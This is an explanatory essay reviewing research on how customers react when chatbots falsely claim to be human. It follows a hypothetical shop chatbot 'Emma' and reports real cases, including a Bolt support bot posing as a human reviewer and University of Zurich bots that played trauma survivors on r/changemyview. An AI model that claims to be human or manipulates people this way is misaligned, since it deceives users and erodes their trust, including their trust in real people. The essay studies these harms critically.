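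Some people also react more strongly than others. Vohs and colleagues call the fear of being a sucker "sugrophobia". People with a lot of it are wary of possible deals, while people with little of it may not even realise that someone has duped them. After reading the same newspaper story about Emma, one customer could therefore be furious with herself and another only mildly surprised.

Self-blame may even protect the deceiver. In the *Sucker Rumination* experiment, researchers told some participants that someone had recently duped them. Among these participants, those who tended to blame themselves harshly felt worse about the deception but were less likely than the others to avoid its source afterwards. Embarrassed customers may also keep quiet, because complaining about Emma means admitting that she fooled them. A company that counts complaints could then conclude that its customers don't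 mind.

All of this research concerns exchanges between people, mostly about money, and it is unclear how far it applies to chatbots. Being fooled by a chatbot might be more humiliating than being fooled by a skilled salesman, because a chatbot is a machine. It might also be less humiliating, since many people now know that chatbots can pass for human, and being fooled by one no longer marks anyone as naive.

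### The chatbot or the company

A customer who feels deceived will want to know who deceived them. The chatbot produced the false sentence, but it did not profit from the extra week, and many people doubt that a machine can intend anything. Rosero and colleagues asked readers of their story about the robot that said it was sore how they would justify its behaviour, and more than a quarter pointed to its programming or its inability to deceive.

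Readers of the three stories tended to blame someone besides the robot when another culprit was easy to find. In the secret filming story, 111 of 161 readers said that the owner or manager of the house had behaved deceptively, and only 16 named the robot's programmer or maker. In the other two stories, about three-quarters or more named nobody besides the robot. Most of the others named a programmer, although 17 readers of the story about the sore robot named the colleague who had helped it or her co-workers.

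The most likely explanation is that readers blamed whoever benefited from the deception. A hidden camera in a rented house is useful to the owner, who could have told the guest about it and didn't, while nobody gains much when a robot complains of back pain. Readers may also have considered the filming a more serious offence and so looked harder for someone to hold responsible. The stories can't distinguish between these explanations.

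Emma's case resembles the filming in this respect. The shop chose the name, benefits from the pretence and could have disclosed it, so the deployer should get most of the blame. The Dutch interviews are consistent with this. The former human resources worker, who had got no useful answer, said that he had talked to "a computer, not with a lady Nina", and he directed his complaint at the company, not Nina. However, most of these customers had realised during the conversation that they were talking to a chatbot. A customer who had believed Emma was human, and told her about a daughter, might well say "she lied to me" before thinking of the shop.

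If nobody can tell who deployed the chatbot, as with a text message from a stranger, the victim has no obvious target for her anger. She knows that someone ran it and profited from it, and she can blame that unknown person or blame herself instead.

### Measuring the feeling

No experiment seems to have assigned people at random to a chatbot that falsely claims to be human and then measured how deceived they felt. *Help! Is My Chatbot Falling into the Uncanny Valley?* (Skjuve, Haugstveit and colleagues, 2019) comes closest. In Norway in 2017, 28 people made small talk with "Ann" for about 15 minutes. Ann was a woman for half of them and the chatbot Mitsuku for the rest. Within each half, the researchers led some participants to believe the truth about Ann and the others to believe the opposite. A researcher relayed Mitsuku's replies by hand and changed the phrases that would have revealed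 that it was a chatbot, such as a remark about not having a body.

Participants who were led to believe that the chatbot was a woman rated the conversation's pleasantness at 5.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0 among those who knew it was a chatbot. With seven people in each group, chance could easily produce such a gap. Three of the seven in the deceived group wrote that it felt like talking to a robot. When the researchers explained the deception and asked all participants whether they had found it negative or problematic, nobody said yes.

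That is some evidence that a false belief about a chatbot needn't upset anyone. But the participants had few other reasons to be upset, unlike a customer who has waited a week for nothing. The researchers gained no money from the pretence and had told participants not to share anything personal, so participants had little to regret saying. They may also have been reluctant to complain, because the person asking the question had set up the deception and given them a gift card.

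Such studies also usually don't record the feeling of being deceived, because participants answer the questions before the debriefing. Participants in the Norwegian experiment filled in their questionnaire before they learned the truth, and those in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* rated their trust in both partners before the reveal. In their impersonation study, Wellyanto and colleagues asked about suspicion before the debriefing because the answers would have been worthless afterwards. To measure the feeling of deception, researchers would have to add a second questionnaire after the debriefing.

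So far, the evidence for each part of the customer's judgement comes from studies of other situations, not of chatbots that claim to be human. The evidence about intention comes from games between people, the evidence about self-blame from research on bad deals between people, and the evidence about good motives mainly from uninvolved people's opinions of fictional robots. A denial probably makes people feel more deceived than silence does, but this is an inference from those studies.

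This would not be hard to test. Researchers could have participants ask a chatbot whether it is human, with the chatbot dodging the question for half of them and answering yes for the other half. They would then tell everyone the truth and ask how deceived and how foolish they felt, and whom they blamed. A third group that never asked would show how people react when the chatbot says nothing about what it is. Without such an experiment, the size of the difference between the effects of dodging and of answering yes is unknown.

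### A pretence that few believed

One small experiment does not fit easily with any account that begins with a false belief. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports that Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and two colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots about their health, work, social life and goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam (unrelated to Cursor's Sam). Participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had told him more, thought him more able to feel and act, and found him more comforting, even though most of them suspected that both were chatbots.

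The customer mentioned her daughter because she thought Emma was a person, which suggests that a pretence changes what people say because they believe it. But Sam apparently got people to say more without convincing most of them that it was human. Laban concludes that "the effect wasn't driven by deception" and that the introduction alone made people respond more socially. People respond to social cues out of habit, and a human name and job title may be enough to trigger this habit.

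Belief may still have played a part. Laban says that almost everyone "knew" that Sam was a chatbot, but according to Dolan's account of the findings they suspected it, which leaves room for doubt. Somebody who thinks there is one chance in four that Sam is human has a good reason to answer him properly, because a curt reply would be rude to a person and a full one takes only a few minutes. Each participant also had two conversations with the same script, which would make almost anyone suspicious by the end of the second. Some of them may have believed Sam was human while they were talking to him and changed their minds later.

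Sam also didn't do better than D12 on every measure. Participants wrote more to Sam, but they expressed stronger emotions, both positive and negative, to D12 and rated it as slightly friendlier. They trusted the two about equally. The study had only 22 participants, some of whom may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted, so any of these differences could shrink or disappear in a larger study.

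If the effect is real, a participant who suspected Sam all along could fairly complain of manipulation, even if she couldn't claim to have been fooled, because the false introduction led her to disclose more than she would have told a chatbot. She may also be harder on herself than the customer who trusted Emma, because she noticed the warning signs and kept talking.

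## When users become angry and when they become frustrated

By the end of the week, the customer with the missing parcel is complaining that it still hasn't come and that Emma, who claimed to be a person, is a chatbot. She would be frustrated about the parcel even if Emma had been honest, and the lie might have angered her even if the parcel had arrived the next morning.

Her frustration starts with how the shop presented Emma. The name, the photograph and the six years on the team led her to expect that Emma could do what an experienced employee can, such as ring the depot or make an exception. Emma did neither, and she waited a week for nothing. She can be frustrated by this even if nobody meant any harm.

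A customer becomes angry with the shop when she decides that it misled her on purpose and gained unfairly from it. *Conversational Breakdown in a Customer Service Chatbot* (Følstad, Law and van As, 2024) draws on appraisal theory, which holds that people's feelings about an event depend on how they interpret it in light of their goals and beliefs. Two customers who each lose a week to a missing parcel can therefore feel differently, one frustrated with a useless service and the other furious with a company she believes lied to her. The shop can help the first customer by finding the parcel, but the second will still want to know why the chatbot said it was human.

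### Expecting a person and getting a chatbot

Expectancy violations are gaps between expected and actual behaviour. They can be pleasant, as when a plain chatbot arranges a refund in ten seconds. Suppose a customer expects help worth 4 out of 10 from a plain chatbot and 7 out of 10 from a humanlike one called Emma. If both deliver 3, the plain chatbot falls short by 1 and Emma by 4. If both deliver 8, both exceed expectations. A humanlike presentation should therefore do the most damage when the chatbot fails.

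Crolic and colleagues tested this idea in *Blame the Bot* (2022), using chat records from an international telecommunications company and four experiments. Customers who were already angry when the chat began were less satisfied with more humanlike chatbots than with less humanlike ones. As Rapp, Boldi and colleagues (2023) note in *How Do People Ascribe Humanness to Chatbots?*, humanlike chatbots also lowered these customers' opinion of the company and their intention to buy from it again. Customers who were not angry did not react this way. Crolic and colleagues attribute the harm to expectancy violation, in which the humanlike design made customers expect too much help before the conversation started.

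The customers in these studies were already angry when they met the chatbot, so the results show that a humanlike design serves angry people badly, but not whether it makes calm people angry. The results also don't show that people hate being deceived by chatbots, because the studies varied how human the chatbot seemed, and a chatbot with a name and a face can still be obviously a chatbot. No customer asked whether it was a person and got a false answer.

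A false claim to be human could create a larger gap between what a customer expects and what she gets than a friendly name does, because a customer who believes the claim expects an employee. But she might also be more patient, since most people forgive a tired employee for a slow or clumsy reply. When she discovers the truth, she may excuse some of the clumsiness because it came from a machine, but become angrier about the claim.

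Law, Følstad and van As (2022), in *Effects of Humanlikeness and Conversational Breakdown on Trust in Chatbots*, varied how humanlike a customer service chatbot was and whether it failed. Their results cast doubt on any effect of humanlikeness on trust. They did not measure anger, so their results are compatible with findings that humanlike design affects it.

Customers also have expectations that don't come from a chatbot's design. Rapp and colleagues read 1,060 real conversations with a customer care chatbot that had few humanlike features. Some users still treated it as a person, while others wrote as if they were filling in a complaint form. The same user could treat it as more or less human within one conversation. The most important factor was whether it had the particular abilities the user needed, which in customer care included recognising that the user was upset. The researchers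 inferred this from how people wrote and didn't ask them what they believed. If they are right, a shop that removes Emma's photograph will lower some customers' expectations but won't control what customers expect.

### Swearing at the chatbot

About one user in ten behaves aggressively towards chatbots and similar programs, for example by swearing at them when they make mistakes, according to Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*. In their first experiment, 175 people used either a humanlike or a plainer chatbot that worked properly, and neither frustration nor aggression increased. In the second, 201 people used chatbots that made a series of errors, and frustration with the errors drove aggression, especially among impulsive people.

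Perceived humanness affected this aggression in three ways. Users who saw the chatbot as more human were more frustrated by its errors, as expected if they had higher expectations of it. They were also more satisfied with the service, though this link is only a correlation, and their satisfaction made them less frustrated. When they did become aggressive, they were less likely to use the most offensive words.

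Customers are more polite to Emma than to a plain chatbot, so a company that counts swear words in its chat logs may wrongly conclude that she annoys them less.

How customers react also depends on the kind of failure. In *AI Chatbots*, a conference paper on online shopping, customers were more aggressive towards highly humanlike chatbots than towards less humanlike ones when the conversation itself went wrong, such as when the chatbot replied inappropriately. Disappointed expectations fully accounted for this difference. When the problem was the result, such as a failed payment, customers were highly aggressive towards both kinds of chatbot.

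This fits the two sources of frustration in Emma's case. A customer who thinks she is writing to somebody capable expects to be understood, so a bizarre answer from Emma is more jarring than one from a plain chatbot. But a missing parcel is a problem whether or not the chatbot seems human, and once a customer has lost money, the chatbot's personality may add little to her frustration.

Research led from the Queensland University of Technology shows that a company can make customers more aggressive without lying about whether its chatbot is human. Professor Dootson and colleagues found that customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned only late in the conversation, after the chatbot had failed, that a human employee could help. These customers were also more likely to cope by dealing with their feelings instead of the problem.

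One explanation is that the late offer changes how customers see the wait, even though it gives them a way to get what they want. They had been dealing with a faulty program, but they now know that the company could have sent them to a person sooner and chose not to. If so, they had begun to feel anger as well as frustration, and discovering that Emma is a chatbot could affect customers in a similar way.

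However, aggression alone doesn't show whether users felt anger or frustration. A customer may swear at a chatbot because she is stuck, without believing that the chatbot or its maker has wronged her.

### Anger that customers don't feel

*Chatbots in Disguise* found that participants wrote more angrily than they said they felt. Its two laboratory experiments, each with two rounds, were set on a food delivery platform. Researchers randomly assigned participants to an agent presented as a chatbot, as ChatGPT or as a human, or to an agent of undisclosed identity. The undisclosed group was the only one in which satisfaction fell and participants showed significant strategic behaviour. That group reported less negative emotion than the others, but its messages were more negative and its satisfaction ratings were the lowest.

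A strategic customer writes what she thinks will get results. Suppose her dinner arrives without the main course and she wants a refund. She may hesitate to be harsh if she knows her complaint will be read by a person who didn't pack the bag, and she may see no point in showing anger if she knows it will be read by a chatbot. When she doesn't know which will read it, she has a reason to show anger, because a person might give in, and if there is no person, she has hurt nobody. With two rounds, people can also learn from the first reply and push harder in the second.

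That would explain how people can feel fairly calm and write furiously. It explains their low satisfaction less well, since someone who is only pretending to be angry has no obvious reason to dislike the service. They might give a low rating to put more pressure on the company, or the uncertainty might be tiresome in a way that people don't describe as a negative emotion. Writing the angry messages may also have calmed people before the researchers asked how they felt.

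These explanations have different consequences for companies that deploy chatbots. If the anger is mostly tactical, hiding what the agent is encourages customers to bargain, and the company may end up paying more in refunds. If the anger is real but short-lived, customers who give up halfway through may leave still angry.

Either way, the agent's identity was undisclosed in the experiments, and being unsure whether an agent is human is different from discovering that it lied. A customer who believes Emma's claim to be human is not unsure, so she should behave more like the people who knew they had a human agent. She may be gentle with Emma all week and become angry only when she reads the newspaper. The company would then see no sign of her anger in the chat log.

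### How quickly the feeling passes

Frustration with a chatbot can disappear within minutes. Følstad and colleagues had 257 people in Britain use an invented bank's chatbot for three tasks. Some had fairly serious tasks, such as reporting an unknown transaction, while others had more routine ones, such as scheduling payments. The chatbot failed in the first, second or third task, or not at all. When it failed on the unknown transaction, it asked whether the customer wanted to make a transaction, then asked them to rephrase, then gave up.

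Before the first task and after each one, participants rated how pleasant they felt on a scale from 1 to 9. These are the averages for those with the more serious tasks:

| When the chatbot failed | Before | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.35 | 6.55 | 6.13 | 6.61 |
| In task 1 | 6.88 | 4.64 | 7.00 | 6.85 |
| In task 2 | 6.97 | 7.10 | 4.60 | 6.63 |
| In task 3 | 6.33 | 6.69 | 6.81 | 3.75 |

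People's scores fell by between two and three points after a failure, and one success restored nearly all of that loss. Their sense of control fell and recovered similarly. The pattern was similar in the routine tasks, perhaps because nobody's own money was at risk. One participant reported being "slightly frustrated but relieved it's only an experiment".

Participants also described their feelings in a word or phrase. After a failure, the most common words were "frustrated" and "annoyed", followed by "disappointed", "confused" and "irritated". Ratings on another scale, from calm to excited, rose significantly only among people whose more serious task failed last, from 3.92 to 5.00. Anger usually stirs people up, so the otherwise flat ratings suggest that most participants were frustrated rather than furious. They had little reason to be furious, because the researchers had told them from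 the start that they would be using a chatbot, and the chatbot admitted that it couldn't help.

Trust recovered less completely than mood. After a success, people again trusted the chatbot with the task it had just done, but their trust in it for customer service generally stayed lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, this general trust averaged 5.1 if the chatbot had never failed, and 4.3, 3.8 or 3.3 if it had failed in the first, second or third of the serious tasks. Følstad and colleagues suggest that trust was lower after later failures because people may remember a recent failure more vividly, or because an early failure may leave the chatbot more time to regain trust.

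Anger at deceit would probably be harder to undo in this way. A successful second task shows that the chatbot can do its job, which the failure had put in doubt, but not that the company is honest. The customer also has to believe the task succeeded before the success can cheer her up. If Emma writes that the parcel is now on its way, a customer who knows that Emma lied about being human may not feel better until it arrives.

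Users also tend to discover the deception at a bad time. The customer learned about Emma from a newspaper after the chat was over, so there was no later task in which the chatbot could make up for it. The customer's situation is closest to that of the participants whose chatbot failed at the end. Their score was 3.75 when the experiment finished, and nobody measured how long it stayed there.

But deceit doesn't always make people lastingly angry. The Norwegians who learned that "Ann" had misled them did not object, and a customer whose parcel arrives on time may not mind learning the truth about Emma. People often calm down over a few days without anyone making amends. An apology might also relieve anger, as completing a task relieves frustration, if the company admits that it misled people and stops. These are guesses, because the bank's chatbot never pretended to be human. To test them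 directly, researchers could let some participants discover a false claim halfway through and then give them a task that goes well.

### When one complaint contains both

Many real complaints involve both an unsolved problem and a chatbot that passes as human. The blog post *Bolt's ChatBot Runs Amok*, by That Privacy Guy, describes a customer of Bolt, a ride and delivery company, whose order arrived with an item missing. The support chatbot acknowledged the missing item but twice refused a refund. It switched personas during the conversation, so that an automated refusal looked like a review by a human.

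The customer had reason to be frustrated about the money and angry about the sham review. The pretence may also have made the refund harder to get, because a customer who believes a person has reviewed and refused the case may give up, while one who knows it was only software may insist on speaking to somebody. If so, the pretence would both insult the customer and block the refund, and no one could tell how much of the annoyance was caused by each.

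Collecting thousands of such complaints wouldn't solve the problem. Customers who got their refund have little reason to write in, even if the chatbot falsely claimed to be human, and many will never find out that the claim was false. Failure also makes people more likely to find out, since they often ask whether they are talking to a machine because it has misunderstood them. Complaints about pretence will therefore come mostly from people whose chatbot also failed, and an analyst could confuse the effects of the two.

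Complainants also choose what to emphasise. A customer who wants her money back has good reason to lead with "your company lied to me", because it is a stronger accusation than "your company was slow". A frustrated customer may also sincerely judge the pretence more harshly than she would have if everything had gone well, because she is looking for someone to blame.

### An experiment to separate them

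A two-by-two experiment could separate the causes. Researchers would randomly assign participants to a chatbot that either says it is an AI when they ask or claims to be human. In each case, it would solve the problem for half of the participants and fail to solve it for the other half. Everyone would learn the truth before rating their anger from 1 to 7. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

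| | Problem solved | Problem not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is an AI | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Claims to be human | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Here, failure by an honest chatbot adds 1.5 points of anger, and a lie by a competent one adds 1.0. People who met both score 5.0, one point more than the 4.0 they would score if the two effects simply added up. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction. The Bolt complaint belongs in the bottom right-hand corner of the table. Without the other three figures, nobody can tell how much of the anger in it came from the failure, the lie, or the combination.

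The bottom row still mixes two effects of the false claim. The claim raises expectations while people believe it, and it gives them a reason to feel deceived when they stop. Researchers could separate these effects by asking about anger and frustration before and after revealing the truth. Any difference between honest and lying chatbots before the reveal would come mainly from expectations, though some participants would already be suspicious. Any increase after the reveal would come from the discovery. Researchers should remind the group with the honest chatbot that it was an AI at the same point, so that both groups answer the second questionnaire after a similar interruption.

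The questions would have to measure anger and frustration separately. "I couldn't get what I needed" describes frustration, while "the company treated me unfairly" is closer to anger. Since anger brings an urge to punish, researchers might also let participants give up a little of their own payment to reduce a bonus for the company. People who are only frustrated would have less reason to do so.

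Participants would need something real to lose, such as part of their fee, because the bank study suggests that people don't take an invented customer's problems very seriously. The honest chatbot isn't a neutral baseline, because knowing from the start that they are talking to a chatbot may change how people react when it fails. Li, Zhang and Chang examined this effect in *The impact of prior chatbot identity disclosure on customer tolerance*.

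The experiment would also have to be fairly large. Researchers would need about 130 people across the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized average effect of lying (*d* = 0.5). They would need about 500 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction in which the effect of lying is half a standard deviation larger after a failure than after a success. Most studies of pretence so far have had far fewer.

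The answer would be useful to a shop. If people whose problem Emma solved became nearly as angry after the reveal as everyone else, a better chatbot wouldn't prevent their anger, and the shop would have to stop Emma from claiming to be human. If they hardly minded, most of the anger in complaints about fake humans would come from bad service, and customers might forgive a lot if Emma was competent.

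## Trust after the pretence is discovered

When the parcel finally arrives, the customer has to decide whether to order from the shop again, and whether to believe the next person who seems to answer her in a chat window, at this shop or any other. Anger will probably make her trust the shop less, but she may still distrust it long after she has calmed down.

### The chatbot and the company

Users tolerate a lot from a chatbot when they know it is one. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had received what the survey called deceptive answers from ChatGPT. Afterwards, 54.1% carried on using it, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. The most common complaints were that answers were oversimplified or out of date, so these people were mostly reacting to poor information rather than to a lie about identity.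 The survey recruited only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, so it missed anyone who had given up on it earlier. About half the respondents blamed ChatGPT's designers for the bad answers, and about a fifth blamed ChatGPT itself.

McGuire, De Cremer and colleagues (2023), in *The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use*, measured how hiding a chatbot affects a company's reputation. In the first of their four studies, 155 people read about an unnamed company whose telephone chatbot sounded exactly like a human. One group read that executives had decided to tell callers about the chatbot, another read that executives had decided not to, and a third read nothing about whether callers would be told. Everyone then rated the company on scales from 1 to 7.

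| | Company tells callers | No information | Company doesn't tell callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the company | 4.90 | 4.41 | 4.06 |
| How ethical it seemed | 5.10 | 4.39 | 3.83 |

The three ethics ratings all differed reliably from one another. Trust in the open company was reliably higher than trust in the other two, but chance could explain the gap between those two (4.41 and 4.06). The study therefore gives good evidence that openness increases trust in a company, but weaker evidence that secrecy reduces it.

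The gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. With roughly 50 people in each group, a study would detect a real difference of that size only about one time in three, so the result doesn't show that secrecy is harmless. The group without information may also not have been a neutral comparison, because some of its members may have guessed that a company with such a lifelike voice meant to fool its callers, and rated it lower for that.

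The secretive company's trust score of 4.06 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so it is too strong to say that deceit destroyed trust. Readers disapproved of the company more clearly than they distrusted it. A customer can think a company behaved badly and still expect it to deliver what she paid for.

The participants in this study only read a short description, and none of them spoke to the chatbot or asked it whether it was human. In what McGuire and colleagues call deceptive use, the company also stayed silent about the chatbot rather than falsely claiming it was human. They suggest that people who had experienced the deception might react more strongly. But the participants also read that executives had deliberately chosen silence, which Emma's customer can only guess. The ratings could therefore understate or overstate how strongly she will react.

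### The people who work there

Employees reacted more strongly than customers. In the second study by McGuire and colleagues, 178 people with full-time jobs played staff at a simulated company called SPARK. In a message, a manager told some of them not to mention the chatbot because the senior manager wanted customers to think a human was helping them. This group's trust in SPARK averaged 3.69, compared with 4.77 among staff told to be open and 4.48 among those given no instruction. In this study, trust was reliably lower with secrecy than with no instruction. Given the opportunity, 53% of the staff told to keep the chatbot secret would have left for another company, compared with 10% of those told to be open and 18% of those given no instruction.

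McGuire and colleagues suggest that employees mind more because they have to take part in the deception. The wording may matter too. The company in the first study didn't notify its callers, while the senior manager at SPARK wanted customers to hold a false belief. If people object mainly to the intention to deceive, they should object more when someone states it explicitly.

A company that doesn't tell customers about its chatbot may harm its former employees' job prospects. McGuire and colleagues asked 50 professional recruiters in China to judge a candidate from a company that either always or never told customers about its chatbot. Of the 25 who saw the candidate from the open company, 22 would have hired that person, compared with 6 of the 25 who saw the candidate from the secretive one. The average offer to the candidate from the secretive company was also about 1,064 yuan a month lower.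 An earlier study, in which 104 people played managers, had results in the same direction.

These effects are very large, but the recruiters had little else to go on, and the description explicitly said that the secretive company's employees deceived their customers. A real CV would list "customer support" and leave out the chatbot, so other recruiters would probably judge Emma's human colleagues less harshly than these did. The colleagues may have more trouble with customers who have read about Emma and now ask every agent to prove they are human.

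### Why a lie can outlast a mistake

Knowledge at Wharton compares two friends who were meant to return a rented DVD for you. One forgets. The other tells you he has returned it, and then you see it on top of his television. The DVD is late in both cases, but you could lend the first friend another one and remind him. A reminder is little use with the second, and his apologies and promises are less convincing, because you can't rely on what he tells you.

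Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tested this difference with 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22. In each of seven rounds, participants received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to give back. The partner was fictitious and returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Participants saw these decisions even when they had kept their money. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants also received a note in which the partner falsely promised to return $12, so the study could separate the effect of the lie from the effect of the partner's selfishness.

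In round 3, straight after the bad treatment, the lie made no difference to how many people passed their money, perhaps because trust was already low in both groups. A gap appeared once partners in both groups began to share fairly. Among people who received no apology or later promise, those whose partner had lied were 15 percentage points less likely to pass in round 4, 30 points in round 5 and 36 points in round 6.

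If customers react in the same way, a survey on the day the newspaper exposes Emma would miss much of the harm, which would appear over the following months as the shop behaved well and got little credit for it.

Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust "never fully recovers" after deception. They found slower recovery in a session of an hour and a half, but they base "never" on a statistical model that projects a lasting gap of 37 points from that session.

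The game also gives a rough idea of when lying is profitable. Averaged over all versions of the experiment, a lying partner would have earned $12.10 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.53 for a partner who took the money without lying. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have earned only $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48. The liar's early advantage of about $7 would have disappeared within three rounds of fair play. A business that depends on regular customers therefore has more reason to worry about this than one that sells to each customer only once.

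The partner in the trust game lied about money and then took it, whereas Emma lied about being a person. A customer may decide that the shop is dishonest about its staff but reliable about parcels, and keep buying from it while ignoring what she reads in the chat window. If so, the trust game exaggerates what the shop stands to lose. The game would be a better guide if Emma had also known that the parcel was lost when she asked the customer to wait.

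### Other companies

The customer may also come to distrust companies that have never lied to her. In *The Defensive Consumer*, a paper about advertising summarised by Florida State University (2007), Darke and Ritchie showed that people who had met a deceptive advertisement responded worse to later ones, both from the same company and from others. They call this process defensive stereotyping. The first deception lowers people's opinion of advertising in general, which makes the next advertiser less credible.

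Disappointment can spread distrust in a similar way. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010) found in *Great expectations and broken promises* that distrust caused by misleading claims and failed products could extend to unrelated products and companies. A humanlike chatbot that raises hopes and then fails might therefore make customers warier of other companies, even if they never conclude that it lied.

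"Stereotyping" suggests prejudice, but with chatbots some of this wider distrust is reasonable. When the customer learns that Emma is a chatbot, she also learns that she can't tell a chatbot from a person. She relied on the same judgement when she decided that the man at the bank last month was human, so she now has less reason to be confident that he was. An exaggerated advertisement for face cream doesn't usually cast doubt on earlier purchases.

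When a customer discovers that a shop's chatbot pretended to be human, the resulting distrust can harm other businesses as well as the shop. For example, the customer may become curt with a bank's agents or stop using its chat window, even if the bank employs real people and says so.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) measured people's trust in AI in general before and after they dealt with an AI agent that had a hidden incentive to influence them. One group also saw notices that exposed the agent's manipulation. After the researchers revealed the incentive to everyone, both groups trusted AI less than they had at the start. Because both groups had met the manipulative agent and heard the explanation, it is hard to say which of the two lowered their trust. In addition, the agent hid its motive but did not hide that it was an AI.

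Even after both groups knew the truth, people who had seen the notices still rated the agent's advice lower than people who learned later. A late discovery may therefore leave some of a deceiver's influence in place. The customer might never believe Emma again but still believe something Emma told her in the first week, such as that the depot loses a lot of parcels.

### Suspecting real people

Gausen and colleagues warned that hidden AI could make people suspicious of anyone they can't see. At the Indian helpline studied by Shah and colleagues, clients' suspicions of the human counsellors roughly tripled in nine months. But those clients may simply have heard more about chatbots, and nobody knows how many had previously discovered that a chatbot had fooled them.

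Similar doubts arise in online dating. The Reddit threads collected for *RealityTest* include one titled "Looked like a bot, talked like a bot, but was not a bot". In another thread, on a forum for Character.AI, where users expect to talk to an AI, a user asks why every bot seems to be a human. Apparently, once people can't tell humans and bots apart, they can doubt that a human is human or that a bot is a bot.

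These titles show that real people attract suspicion, but not how often, or whether an earlier deception caused it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* asked its volunteers about their trust in people generally, including whether it is better to be cautious with strangers until they prove trustworthy, but only before they learned that one partner was an AI. Asking the same questions again a few days after the reveal would have shown whether the discovery had made the volunteers more suspicious of strangers.

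Such suspicion harms people wrongly taken for chatbots, in ways that are hard for others to see. A customer may withhold details that a human agent needs to solve her problem. Someone on a dating site may stop replying without giving a reason, leaving the other person no chance to prove they are human.

### The bots on r/changemyview

In 2025, members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview learned that some of the users who had argued with them were not real people. The forum has almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to change it, and award a "delta" to a reply that succeeds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted replies written by language models. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, while the archive that Reddit later let the moderators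 release contains 1,532.

*Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists some of the characters the bots played, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In playing them, the bots falsely claimed to be human without anyone asking whether they were. A bot that begins a comment with "I'm a male survivor" is claiming to be a man.

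Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive and found that 42.9% of the comments claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a past trauma. Nearly two-thirds relied on supposed first-hand experience, but only 3.9% relied on formal credentials. A reader can't check whether a stranger really spent a night in a foreign hospital the way she can check an argument, and the story should change her mind only if it happened.

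The Zurich researchers' paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that two of their three kinds of AI comment earned deltas, the forum's mark for changing someone's view, 17% to 18% of the time. The third kind earned them 9% of the time, compared with 3% for comments by the forum's users. The paper also reports that users never raised concerns that an AI had written the comments.

Some members may have had doubts and kept them to themselves, so their silence is weaker evidence of belief than it seems. The researchers delayed every reply by at least ten minutes, so members could not use speed as a clue. One of the forum's rules also seems to discourage members from calling each other fake, since the moderators had to explain that the rule did not apply to discussion of the experiment.

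The researchers told the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment was over, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. The members therefore learned of the deception through exposure rather than admission, and Schilke and Reimann's experiments suggest that exposure reduces trust more. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university for a public apology. They wrote that the forum was "a decidedly human space" and that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish.

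Much of this anger had causes other than the pretence of being human. The researchers had not asked for consent, and in some cases they used AI to infer members' age, ethnicity and politics from their old posts. Members would probably still have objected if the chatbot had been labelled as an AI.

Trust came up in some of the roughly 1,500 comments on the moderators' announcement, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could do its job if they didn't. One Retraction Watch reader wrote that they would become "unpersuadable" if such AI became common, because they changed their mind online only when they sensed a person was there. Another reader thought this trust had been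 misplaced from the start.

A third reader described a small Reddit group about an old video game. They knew many of its members well and had no doubt that the group was human. Somebody did not accept this familiarity as proof and replied that the reader should "double check some of the people" in it.

Comments like these come from people who cared enough to write, so researchers can't tell from them how the average member's trust changed. Jaidka and Ahmed later analysed the bots' writing, but not the members' reactions. Researchers could find part of the answer in Reddit's records. If members became harder to persuade, the share of human comments that earn deltas should have fallen after 26 April, compared with the same months in earlier years. Researchers could also count how often members accused each other of being bots. They would have to allow for the general spread of AI writing over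 the same period, perhaps by comparing r/changemyview with debating forums that were not part of the experiment.

### Apology and repair

A shop caught passing off its chatbot as human will probably apologise and promise to behave better. Schweitzer and colleagues tested both responses in the trust game. Before round 3, some participants received a note from their partner promising to return $9 every time, some received an apology, some received both and some received neither. When the partner had been greedy but had not lied, the promise raised the share of participants who passed their money in that round by 58 percentage points. After a lie, it raised the share by only about 7 points. The apology alone had no reliable effect in either case.

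After the last round, participants whose partner had lied, then apologised and made a promise, rated their trust at 2.64 out of 7 on average. The average was 3.48 among those whose partner had taken the money without saying anything and had never apologised or made a promise.

A more specific apology than the partner's might work, as Schweitzer and colleagues accept. The partner wrote, "I really screwed up," and regretted taking so much money, but didn't mention the lie, explain it or offer any money back. The shop could admit that it let customers think Emma was a person, say why, and compensate those who waited because of Emma's messages.

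The Zurich researchers' apology had a similar weakness. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the study was important enough to justify breaking it. The moderators replied that nobody had properly addressed their concerns.

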